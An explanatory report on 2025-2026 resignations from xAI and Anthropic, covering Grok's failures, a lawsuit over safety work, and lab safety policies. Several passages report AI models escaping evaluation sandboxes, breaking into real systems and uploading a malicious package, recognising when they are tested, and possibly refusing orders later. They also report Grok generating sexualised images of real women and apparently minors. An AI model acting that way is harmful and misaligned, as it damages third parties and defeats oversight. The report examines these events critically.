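| Jimmy Ba | About 10 February 2026 | None | University of Toronto |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Not known | Not known |
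| Zihang Dai | Mid-March 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| Guodong Zhang | Mid-March 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| Manuel Kroiss | Late March 2026 | Not known | Not known |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | Not known | Not known |

Several of the 2026 dates come from AI Directory, a minor site that summarises other outlets' reporting, and the account of Yang's exit comes from Tech.az, another minor site. The order of the exits is better established because it matches the running count that larger outlets kept.

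Wu and Ba announced their exits on X within about a day of each other. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* noted that neither gave a reason. Both spoke positively about their time at xAI, and Ba thanked Musk, according to Curry (2026) in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. The press soon grouped their exits with resignations at other AI companies that week.

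By mid-March, nine of the eleven co-founders other than Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026). Kroiss, who led pre-training, told people that month that he was leaving. Nordeen left last, a day before The Next Web published *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), and Musk is the only founder still at the company. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* describes Nordeen as Musk's main operational lieutenant, who had followed him from Tesla and helped carry out the mass layoffs at Twitter in 2022.

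### Grok's failures

Musk founded xAI as what he said would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Grok then had some of the worst public failures of any major AI system.

On 8 July 2025 users of X noticed that Grok was praising Hitler. It called itself "MechaHitler" and made hostile remarks about people with Jewish surnames. According to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*, xAI apologised publicly and blamed "deprecated code" and the extremist views of users on X. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok's biases at the time, says xAI had given Grok clumsy instructions to counter a supposed bias when it should have fixed the model itself. The accounts overlap, since a bad instruction can also be bad code, but they differ on whether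 the episode was an accident or a result of Musk's aim that Grok should reject whatever he considered "woke".

Musk released Grok 4, a more powerful model, the next day. xAI published no system card with it, so outsiders could not see what tests the company had run or what risks it had found. Researchers at rival labs objected on X. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the company's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation reckless. Marks conceded that other labs' release practices had problems too, but the central complaint, that xAI had published no report, was easy to verify. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a short model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

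The third failure came around the turn of the year, when users found that Grok would "digitally undress" women in photographs. Many of the women were real people, and some of the pictures appeared to show minors, CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. In *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, Hinchliffe (2026) contrasted the uproar with xAI's announcement on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion. xAI restricted the image tool to paying users and promised to do better. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still online.

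In the spring of 2025, xAI asked its human data team, which helps shape Grok's answers, to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". Two former employees confirmed receiving it, and The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that it alarmed some of the team. Some content moderation requires looking at unpleasant material, so the waiver is not damning by itself, and xAI's reason for needing it matters more.

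According to the Post's findings, summarised in The Independent, Grok was lagging behind ChatGPT in the iPhone app charts, and Musk told engineers to emphasise sexual features, including flirtatious AI companions and explicit images, to keep users hooked. Safety staff warned that this could cause huge problems, but the company did not heed them. Grok later climbed to sixth place among free apps in the United States. If the account is right, the weak safeguards were partly a commercial decision that better testing alone would not have changed.

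### Babuschkin and De Kraker

Babuschkin is the only co-founder whose stated reasons for leaving included AI safety. He announced in August 2025 that he was starting Babuschkin Ventures to support safety research and back AI start-ups. He wrote that a conversation with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, had influenced him. He also praised xAI and wrote warmly about his colleagues there.

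He did not give Grok's praise of Hitler about five weeks earlier as a reason for leaving, although the timing suggests a possible link. Anyone with his experience and money might want to fund research. His exit shows that he thought safety deserved more work, but he may also have thought that xAI was doing its share. Because he voiced no concern at the time about harm from xAI's own models, his exit falls just short of a safety-motivated departure. An interview in which he criticised xAI's safeguards would change that.

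Benjamin De Kraker's exit was much more openly a protest, but over what employees could say. In February 2025 he posted on X his own ranking of AI models by coding ability, which put Grok 3, then unreleased, behind several OpenAI models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or be fired, claiming that he had revealed confidential information by acknowledging that Grok 3 existed. Musk had already talked about the model in public. De Kraker refused to delete the post and resigned.

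He resigned publicly and gave a clear reason, but he did not accuse xAI of building anything harmful, so his departure doesn't count as safety-motivated either. His case does help explain why others were quiet, because an employee who has seen a colleague threatened with dismissal over an opinion about coding ability has good reason to keep criticism of the safeguards out of a farewell post.

### The safety staff

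Three senior people who worked on Grok's behaviour left in the weeks before the image scandal. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety for reasoning and post-training (the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour); and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. All three announced their departures on X without giving a reason.

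Mu raised no objections in his farewell post. He wrote that it had been a privilege to lead the safety team through its first official risk management framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training. These were real achievements at a company that had released Grok 4 without a system card a few months earlier. The post may have been sincere, or he may have kept it polite because of an agreement.

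Circumstantial evidence points towards disagreement. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* reported that the exits coincided with tension over Musk's resistance to limits on image generation. One insider said Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content, while staff were raising concerns. That would give a head of product safety an obvious reason to leave. A safety motive is therefore plausible for these quiet departures, but the insider described Musk's mood, not the motives of Stark, Mu or Chen.

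These exits came before the undressing scandal, so the scandal cannot have caused them. It is more likely that the exits helped cause the scandal, since a team that has just lost its leaders is less able to stop users abusing an image tool. This is hard to show, though, because if Musk was overruling the safety staff, they might have failed to prevent the abuse even if they had stayed.

It is also unclear how large the loss was. The Post reported that xAI's whole safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, in which case three departures would have emptied it. But at least five named people, including Kim and the researcher Alex Pan, worked on safety or model behaviour at xAI in the second half of the year, so the figure must depend on who is counted. Either number is tiny for a company that had thousands of people producing and labelling training data.

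### What former employees said

After Wu and Ba left, two former employees spoke anonymously to The Verge about safety at xAI. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship, according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. That person also said employees survived by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

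"Zero safety" is an exaggeration if Mu's team wrote a risk framework and did safety training. But the people who decide on product features can still ignore a framework, and researchers have found this gap between policy and practice in ethics work at larger technology companies.

Both sources had recently left xAI, and one said many colleagues had grown disillusioned with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* also reported Musk's explanation that he had reorganised xAI to "improve speed of execution". In his post, Musk did not address the safety claims or name the people removed in the reorganisation, so readers cannot tell from it who resigned and who was pushed out.

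The Decoder's headline went further than its evidence. The former employees described the mood among staff, but their published remarks don't establish why any particular founder left. They also complained about more than safety. One said the company was "stuck in the catch-up phase", and the one who saw "zero safety" also said xAI took "almost zero risky bet". Both kinds of complaint may well have mattered to them, but the quotations don't show whether either would have stayed if xAI had been just as careless about safety but ahead of its competitors.

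### Devin Kim's dismissal

The most detailed account of safety at xAI comes from Kim, who joined in April 2024, when the company had about thirty employees. He says xAI fired him on 15 September 2025 for raising safety concerns. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed his complaint, *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), in a California court on 9 June 2026. No court has tested the allegations. xAI and SpaceX, which owned xAI by then, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

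Kim had worked on safety data at Scale AI, which supplies training data to other AI firms. He chose xAI partly because of Musk's public warnings about AI, and spoke to Hendrycks and the co-founder Guodong Zhang about safety before accepting the job. From December 2024 he reported to Jimmy Ba. He says he complained over the following months that xAI put too few resources into safety and that Grok might give usable advice on bombs or biological weapons. In July 2025 he proposed tougher tests for biological risks and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. His proposal is consistent with Hendrycks's statement that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, since Kim may have considered those tests too weak.

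He attributes remarks to Ba including "AI safety is useless" and "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba also allegedly misrepresented aspects of a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid EU-required testing, until Musk intervened.

After the Hitler posts, Kim moved to the safety team full-time. Working with Hendrycks, he studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, concluded that it did, and sent a report to the legal department in August. He briefed Musk on the project on 12 September and was due to demonstrate it to the company's leaders the following week. Kim says that three days after the briefing, Ba took him to an interview room, told him the project was "not working out" and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there were no grounds for the firing. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and received no answer.

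Kim's account is more credible than an ordinary grievance because he gives dates and names at least six people who could contradict him. If Hendrycks confirms the call under oath, Ba's reason for the dismissal will be hard to defend. But Kim wants damages, and his lawyers filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market debut, when bad publicity would do the most harm. The same month, he became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, so the most important witness is a close colleague. Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting, which would be a motive unrelated to safety.

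Kim blames Ba and defends Musk, who he says expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly. The anonymous former employees and the Post's sources blame Musk. These accounts may not conflict much, because they mostly concern different hazards. A chief executive could want tests for biological weapons and bias and still dislike limits on sexual images. If Ba had also been the main obstacle to safe images, his exit in February should have helped, but explicit pictures were still online in June.

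Kim's lawyers add that "most of the safety team left xAI" after his dismissal, but they give no names, numbers or reasons. Their claim is consistent with the exits of Stark, Mu and Chen. They may be referring to those exits, in which case the claim is not independent evidence of wider departures.

### Other reasons for the founders to leave

The idea that the founders left over safety rests mainly on timing. Eight of the eleven left between January and March 2026, just after the image scandal. But SpaceX bought xAI in February, and Musk reorganised it the same month, so the timing fits at least three explanations equally well. The timing of the earlier exits fits the safety explanation badly, because Kosic and Szegedy left before Grok praised Hitler, and Babuschkin left before the image scandal.

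The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) treats the merger as a major factor in the founders' departures, arguing that it altered reporting lines and responsibilities and ended the start-up way of working. People who join a twelve-person company often dislike working in a division of a much larger one. The outlet quotes no founder and is inferring this from the circumstances, but most of the exits did come in the weeks after the deal.

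The merger also made people rich. It valued xAI at $250 billion, so a 0.1% stake would be worth $250 million on paper. The Decoder reported that several people who had left were using money from the merger to start companies, including Nuraline, which builds AI infrastructure. The money explains how people could afford to leave better than why they wanted to. It could also have been a reason to stay, because SpaceX was months from its stock-market debut and some shares may have depended on continued employment. The terms of the founders' shares are not public.

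Musk's explanation, posted on X in March, was that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up. This account is self-serving, since it presents the loss of his entire founding team as a plan, but his later conduct supports it. xAI reorganised several more times, shed dozens of staff, and lost a number of newly appointed project leaders. It cut people working on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and on Macrohard, an AI agent project.

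The cuts continued long after the founders had left. By November 2026 SpaceX's AI group had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of that team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Their product had caused the scandal, but there is no evidence that safety was the reason for the layoffs. If Musk also forced out some of the founders, their exits were effectively dismissals.

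xAI was also losing to its competitors. Outlook Business cited a Financial Times report of tension over the performance of its models, which matches the complaints of the former employees about catching up. Musk eventually admitted as much. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarises a report by The Information that in August he told staff at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind". The account came from five anonymous insiders. Ambitious researchers have good reason to leave a lab that is behind, and anyone leaving for that reason would have little to gain by saying so publicly.

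Exhaustion probably contributed too. Kim says he lived in the office for his first four months, and Yang cited his health. Burnout alone is a poor explanation for eight exits in three months, but it strengthens every other reason to leave.

The people who left xAI came from all over the company, which suggests that safety was not the main cause. If it had been, the exits should have been concentrated among people who worked on safety or cared about it. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported that in the year before February 2026 xAI had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Safety staff left at a high rate, but so did the founders who ran pre-training and operations.

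Ba's exit is the clearest reason not to count the founders as safety departures. He was one of the two founders whose farewells prompted the February headlines, and the articles about them usually mentioned the image scandal. If Kim's allegations are even half true, Ba had spent the previous year blocking safety work.

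## Anthropic, February 2026: Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until 9 February 2026, his last day, when he posted his resignation letter on X. He gave his reasons in such general terms that it is hard to tell how far he was criticising Anthropic. Two co-founders left xAI the same week without giving reasons.

### His work at the company

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 after a PhD at Oxford, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In early 2025 the company announced a new team of ten, led by Sharma, to make models harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training), automate red teaming, and develop ways to monitor people who misuse models and models that misbehave by themselves. The team did research alongside a larger Safeguards organisation,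 which built the protections into products and maintained the rules for users. Some of the team's research went into use.

In his letter, Sharma said he was glad to have worked on sycophancy research, one of the first safety cases, and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which he also helped put into production. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People often like agreement and flattery, so a model can learn to please them even when that makes its answers less accurate.

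His final project was a study of how assistants may distort their users' judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment that misstates their opinion.

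The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. The most common severe kind was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word over 50 or more exchanges, and a few users later regretted sending them.

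Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training on their approval could make the problem worse. The researchers also found that risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend is less certain, because it comes only from conversations on which users chose to submit feedback, and the mix of those users may have changed.

The study is Sharma's most specific published evidence of harm from Anthropic's products. But it is poor evidence that the company was silencing him, because it appeared under Anthropic's name while he still worked there. Google's lawyers, by contrast, had made Nicholas Carlini tone down a paper.

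### What the letter claims and leaves out

Sharma began by thanking his colleagues and praising their sincerity, intellectual brilliance, kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic and that he was especially proud of recent efforts to help the company live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms".

He then gave two reasons for leaving. The first was that the world is "in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", including AI and bioweapons. He argued that humanity's wisdom has to grow as fast as its power to affect the world. The second was that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in society, and in the organisation, where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

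The most informative part of the letter is a footnote to that last clause. In it, Sharma wrote that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents. One was called *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*, and the title of the other proposed using "internal transparency and accountability" to strengthen the company's safety mission. He said he would like to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. The footnote appears in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a copy of the letter he published on Substack later that week. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted the letter without its footnotes, and readers of such copies would have missed the clearest sign that the pressures had something to do with safety.

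Sharma did not name a decision, model, policy or manager. He did not claim that any product was unsafe, ask Anthropic to change anything, or urge others to leave. He also did not mention human extinction, although many readers took "peril" to mean that.

Sharma hoped to take a poetry degree, to write in a way that treated poetic and scientific truth as equally valid, and to do more coaching, facilitation and community building. He said he would move back to the UK and "become invisible", according to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the 'world is in peril'*. In his Substack post, he wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected invitations to podcasts and news programmes. He added that he had a lot to share but would first spend some time in silence.

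### A charge, a change of life, or both

Several outlets read the letter as an indirect criticism of Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted it as suggesting that the company had drifted from its founding principles, and added its own examples, including money from authoritarian regimes and work with the US Department of Defense. The American Bazaar thought Sharma was hinting at a gap between what Anthropic says about safety and what it does. Others noted that he left days after the company launched its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and speculated that the rush to release products had weakened safety testing. NDTV attributed that speculation to people online.

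The footnote gives this reading some support, since writing a document about strengthening a safety mission suggests Sharma thought it could be stronger. But the specific accusations all came from the press. He may have been thinking of military contracts, launch dates or something no outsider has heard of. The word "pressures" could refer to orders from executives, competition from other labs, or the temptation to put a deadline first.

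Others read the resignation as a personal change of direction. In a Sky News analysis, *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, Manthorpe (2026) concluded that Sharma was leaving to write poetry, for vague reasons to do with values. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked his "extreme vagueposting". South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) was more sympathetic and called the letter a "moral resignation" that lamented without accusing anyone. A personal change of direction fits Sharma's plans and his praise for colleagues, but it doesn't explain why he mentioned the organisation's pressures, which he could easily have left out.

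Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, suggested more cynically that such resignations may often be advertisements for the departing employee or their next start-up, though he conceded that if Sharma had an ulterior motive, it seemed to have little to do with AI. Money is also an unlikely motive, since Sharma wrote that he did not know what he would do next. On the standard four-year schedule, someone who joined in August 2023 would also have given up more than a third of their original shares by leaving in February 2026, although the terms of Sharma's grant are not public.

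He probably left for both reasons, since they overlapped in his work. In *Who's in Charge?* he and his colleagues argued that each person must discover their own values and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them. The paper cited the writers David J. Temple and Rob Burbea, whom Sharma also credited in the letter's footnotes. Someone who believes this could easily conclude that he should write poetry, and that a company under commercial pressure was a hard place to act on his values.

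Sharma cited the pressures inside Anthropic as part of his reason for leaving, and his footnote linked them to the company's safety mission, so his exit narrowly counts as a safety-motivated departure. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem was without seeing the two documents.

### The company's response

Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work on AI safety research, but that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. This was accurate, and some outlets had overstated his role. The Decoder, for example, had described his team as the group responsible for keeping AI models safe, which was closer to the job of the larger Safeguards organisation. But his job title has no bearing on whether staff faced the pressures he described, and Anthropic's statement, as CNN reported it, did not address those pressures.

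When Sky News asked for a comment, Anthropic declined and pointed to a tweet in which a member of staff thanked Sharma for his work. The tweet is weak evidence about the substance of his letter, since a colleague could sincerely thank him whether or not they agreed with it. Sharma was on friendly terms with at least some of his colleagues. In another footnote he recalled reading a Mary Oliver poem to three of them at a team retreat in 2024.

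### How one week became a wave

CNN described "a wave" of researchers and executives sounding the alarm as they left. Global News' *AI anthropic safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* called Sharma's resignation the latest in a wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) led a newsletter on 12 February. Several outlets grouped Sharma with Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI on 11 February, and with xAI founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba.

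Hitzig left over advertising. In an essay in The New York Times, she wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that ads based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, but Hitzig expected commercial incentives to weaken those promises, Tech Brew reported. Unlike Sharma, she named a specific decision and made a prediction that outsiders could check.

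Wu and Ba had made no complaint, so including them in a safety protest doubles its size from two people to four. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) more accurately limited its headline to OpenAI and Anthropic, but still described the people who left that week as researchers who built safety guardrails. That description fits Sharma's job much better than it fits Hitzig, who complained about advertising.

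Treating the resignation as part of a wave of departures also led to misreadings of the letter. Global News listed sycophancy among the crises that worried Sharma, though he had mentioned it as a research topic. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that "the safety team" faced constant pressures, though he had written about the whole organisation. It then recalled the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, who quit in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", an accusation Sharma did not make.

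Anthropic published a report on the risks of its latest model two days after Sharma left. South First argued that the public had merged this report and his letter into one story, in which a safety researcher fled just as his employer admitted that its model was dangerous. Sharma did not mention the report, and Axios noted that Anthropic had rated the risk as low.

Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that the wave of departures was partly an illusion, because exits from AI companies have become more newsworthy and outsiders notice more clusters of them. He also thought that growing arguments over how to use AI might be leading more worried employees to leave. Both explanations could be true, and a single week is too short to distinguish between them.

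Sharma's post drew about a million views in 48 hours, Fortune (2026) reported, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024. That same week, an essay by Matt Shumer, the head of an AI start-up, which was mainly a warning about jobs, had 56 million views in 36 hours, according to Axios.

The grouping was partly justified because Sharma and Hitzig shared a research concern, though Sharma did not give it as his reason for leaving. Hitzig feared that companies would exploit what people confide to chatbots about health and relationships, and Sharma's last study had found the greatest potential for harm in conversations on those subjects.

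Other departures from Anthropic that month do not fit well with a story of staff leaving in protest. Hawley reported that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to "start something new". When Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, became OpenAI's head of preparedness, he warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI. His warning was stronger than anything in Sharma's letter, but he was explaining why he wanted to do more safety work at a rival, not protesting against Anthropic.

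### The pause pledge, fifteen days later

On 24 February Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, had defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. For instance, Anthropic would need strong protections against misuse before a model became useful to someone making a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

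Anthropic dropped that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, says the company instead promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only under narrower conditions. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the board approved the change unanimously. The new policy also calls for a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside experts reviewing some of the reports.

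The company's main reason was competition. It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

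This argument is reasonable if a pause would just let a less careful company take the lead. But every lab can say the same of its rivals, and then none of them ever pauses. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic has now released itself from its promise in that situation.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that it had been easy to mistake the policy for a binding promise. If he is right, Anthropic gave up less in February than the headlines suggested, but outsiders had also been relying on a weaker promise than they thought. The changelog in Anthropic's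 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 2026.

It is unclear whether Sharma was hinting at the lost pledge. He resigned fifteen days before Anthropic announced the change, and he did not mention the policy. He may have known that a rewrite was coming, since such documents take time to draft, but there is no public evidence that he did or that he objected to it. The announcement shares some language with his second document, which discussed "transparency and accountability". Anthropic said its new measures would increase both. These are stock phrases in corporate governance, and if the resemblance meant anything, it would suggest that the company had taken some of his advice.

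## Anthropic, September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, seven months after Mrinank Sharma did. In a thread on X, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He was more specific about his concerns than Sharma had been. Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic then said publicly that he was right about what people there believed.

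Early reports differed on the day the thread was posted. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dated it to Monday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated it to late Tuesday, which matches the 8 September date in a later Fortune (2026) article.

### A summer of break-ins

That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models they were testing had broken into real computer systems. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed an attack on 16 July. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), OpenAI's models had got round the controls isolating them during an internal evaluation and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* grouped the attack with later news from Anthropic as escapes from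 internal testing.

Anthropic had mistakenly left some cybersecurity exercises connected to the open internet, and Claude models working on them gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic disclosed three such cases. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a fourth from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported finding nothing else as serious.

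At first Anthropic said the models seemed to think the systems were part of the simulation. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, it admitted that this was too strong. Its researchers had found that Claude discounted or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and sometimes carried on despite the risk of harm. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers replayed the exercise and told the model plainly that its actions affected the real internet, it no longer uploaded the package, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a way to simulate the upload.

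These results only partly support Coxon's argument. The model mostly obeyed once someone told it the truth, and Anthropic found no sign that it pursued any goal except solving the exercise. But the company needed several weeks and a second look to understand what the model had been doing.

In July, employees of the frontier labs also signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatories, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports more than 1,100. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. According to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*, they included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's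 chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated the incidents. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. Both companies were also preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, Nolan reported. American law would require both companies to disclose their business risks, possibly including human extinction, to investors.

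### A pre-training researcher

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain, was little known publicly before he resigned. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* gives the fullest account of his life. At school he won silver and bronze medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then studied mathematics at Cambridge and briefly tried commodity trading. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI.

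Coxon specialised in pre-training, which Will DePue, a former colleague, described as "building the brain" that someone else then trains to behave. DePue also called him a "normal researcher" with the usual worries. At school Coxon had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that surpasses human ability and may escape human control. At OpenAI he noticed when safety staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo left, but he assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. A friend tried to persuade him that pre-training might endanger the world, but he carried on.

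He was particularly interested in models' progress in mathematics, which was much faster than he had expected. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored high enough at the Olympiad for a silver medal, the same medal he had won eight years earlier.

Coxon moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it was known for its work on safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams. He told Axios he had been there for four months. TechSpot says he moved in July, which would mean he stayed two months, but Coxon is the better source for his own start date.

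Coxon left two months short of Anthropic's six-month vesting threshold and so gave up his stake there, but he kept shares in OpenAI. Bad news for Anthropic could help OpenAI, its main rival. However, he criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic and later suggested a ban that would hurt both companies.

Coxon's career makes it hard to portray him as a campaigner who joined a lab to denounce it. But he had never worked on a safety team at either company, and had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

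### His charge against each company

Coxon complained that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called joining that race a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch from "a private company's Slack". These passages appear in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

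Coxon's main fear was recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use models to help with research. If models take over more of that work, each generation could build a more capable successor with less human help, leaving people less time to check each one before it built the next. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that once this process was under way, systems might improve to the point of refusing orders.

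He told Axios that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them. This weakens the main method of checking them, since a model may behave well in a test because it is a test. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, Claude mistook real systems for part of an exercise. In both cases, the developers could not rely on the model's behaviour in one setting to predict its behaviour in the other.

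Coxon told CNN that there was currently "no risk of extinction", because the worst that today's systems could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. But he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He said colleagues at Anthropic used the words "endgame" and "crunch time" for the next year or two.

In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said he had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was "not under control". No single event made him resign.

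Coxon spoke more favorably of Anthropic in interviews than in his thread. He had written in the thread that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and that he did not think it was cutting corners, Gonzales reported. He also told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors. Anyone who read only the thread could easily have thought he was accusing Anthropic of neglecting its tests.

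His position is consistent if "responsibly" refers to taking part in the race at all. In his view, Anthropic could run every test it had promised and still have no right to start building systems it did not know how to control. He also predicted that competition would eventually make companies, including Anthropic, "skip steps in the oversight process", but he offered no evidence that Anthropic had already done so.

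That February, Anthropic had defended dropping its pause pledge by pointing to less careful rivals, the same argument Coxon was now attacking. He didn't deny that rivals mattered, but he thought people at Anthropic sometimes suffered from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. If they overestimated how reckless others were, they would also overestimate how much good they did by staying ahead.

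Coxon's ranking of the two companies has some outside support. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index, Gonzales reported. Both received a D+ for existential safety, the category closest to Coxon's concern. The institute considered evidence only up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack.

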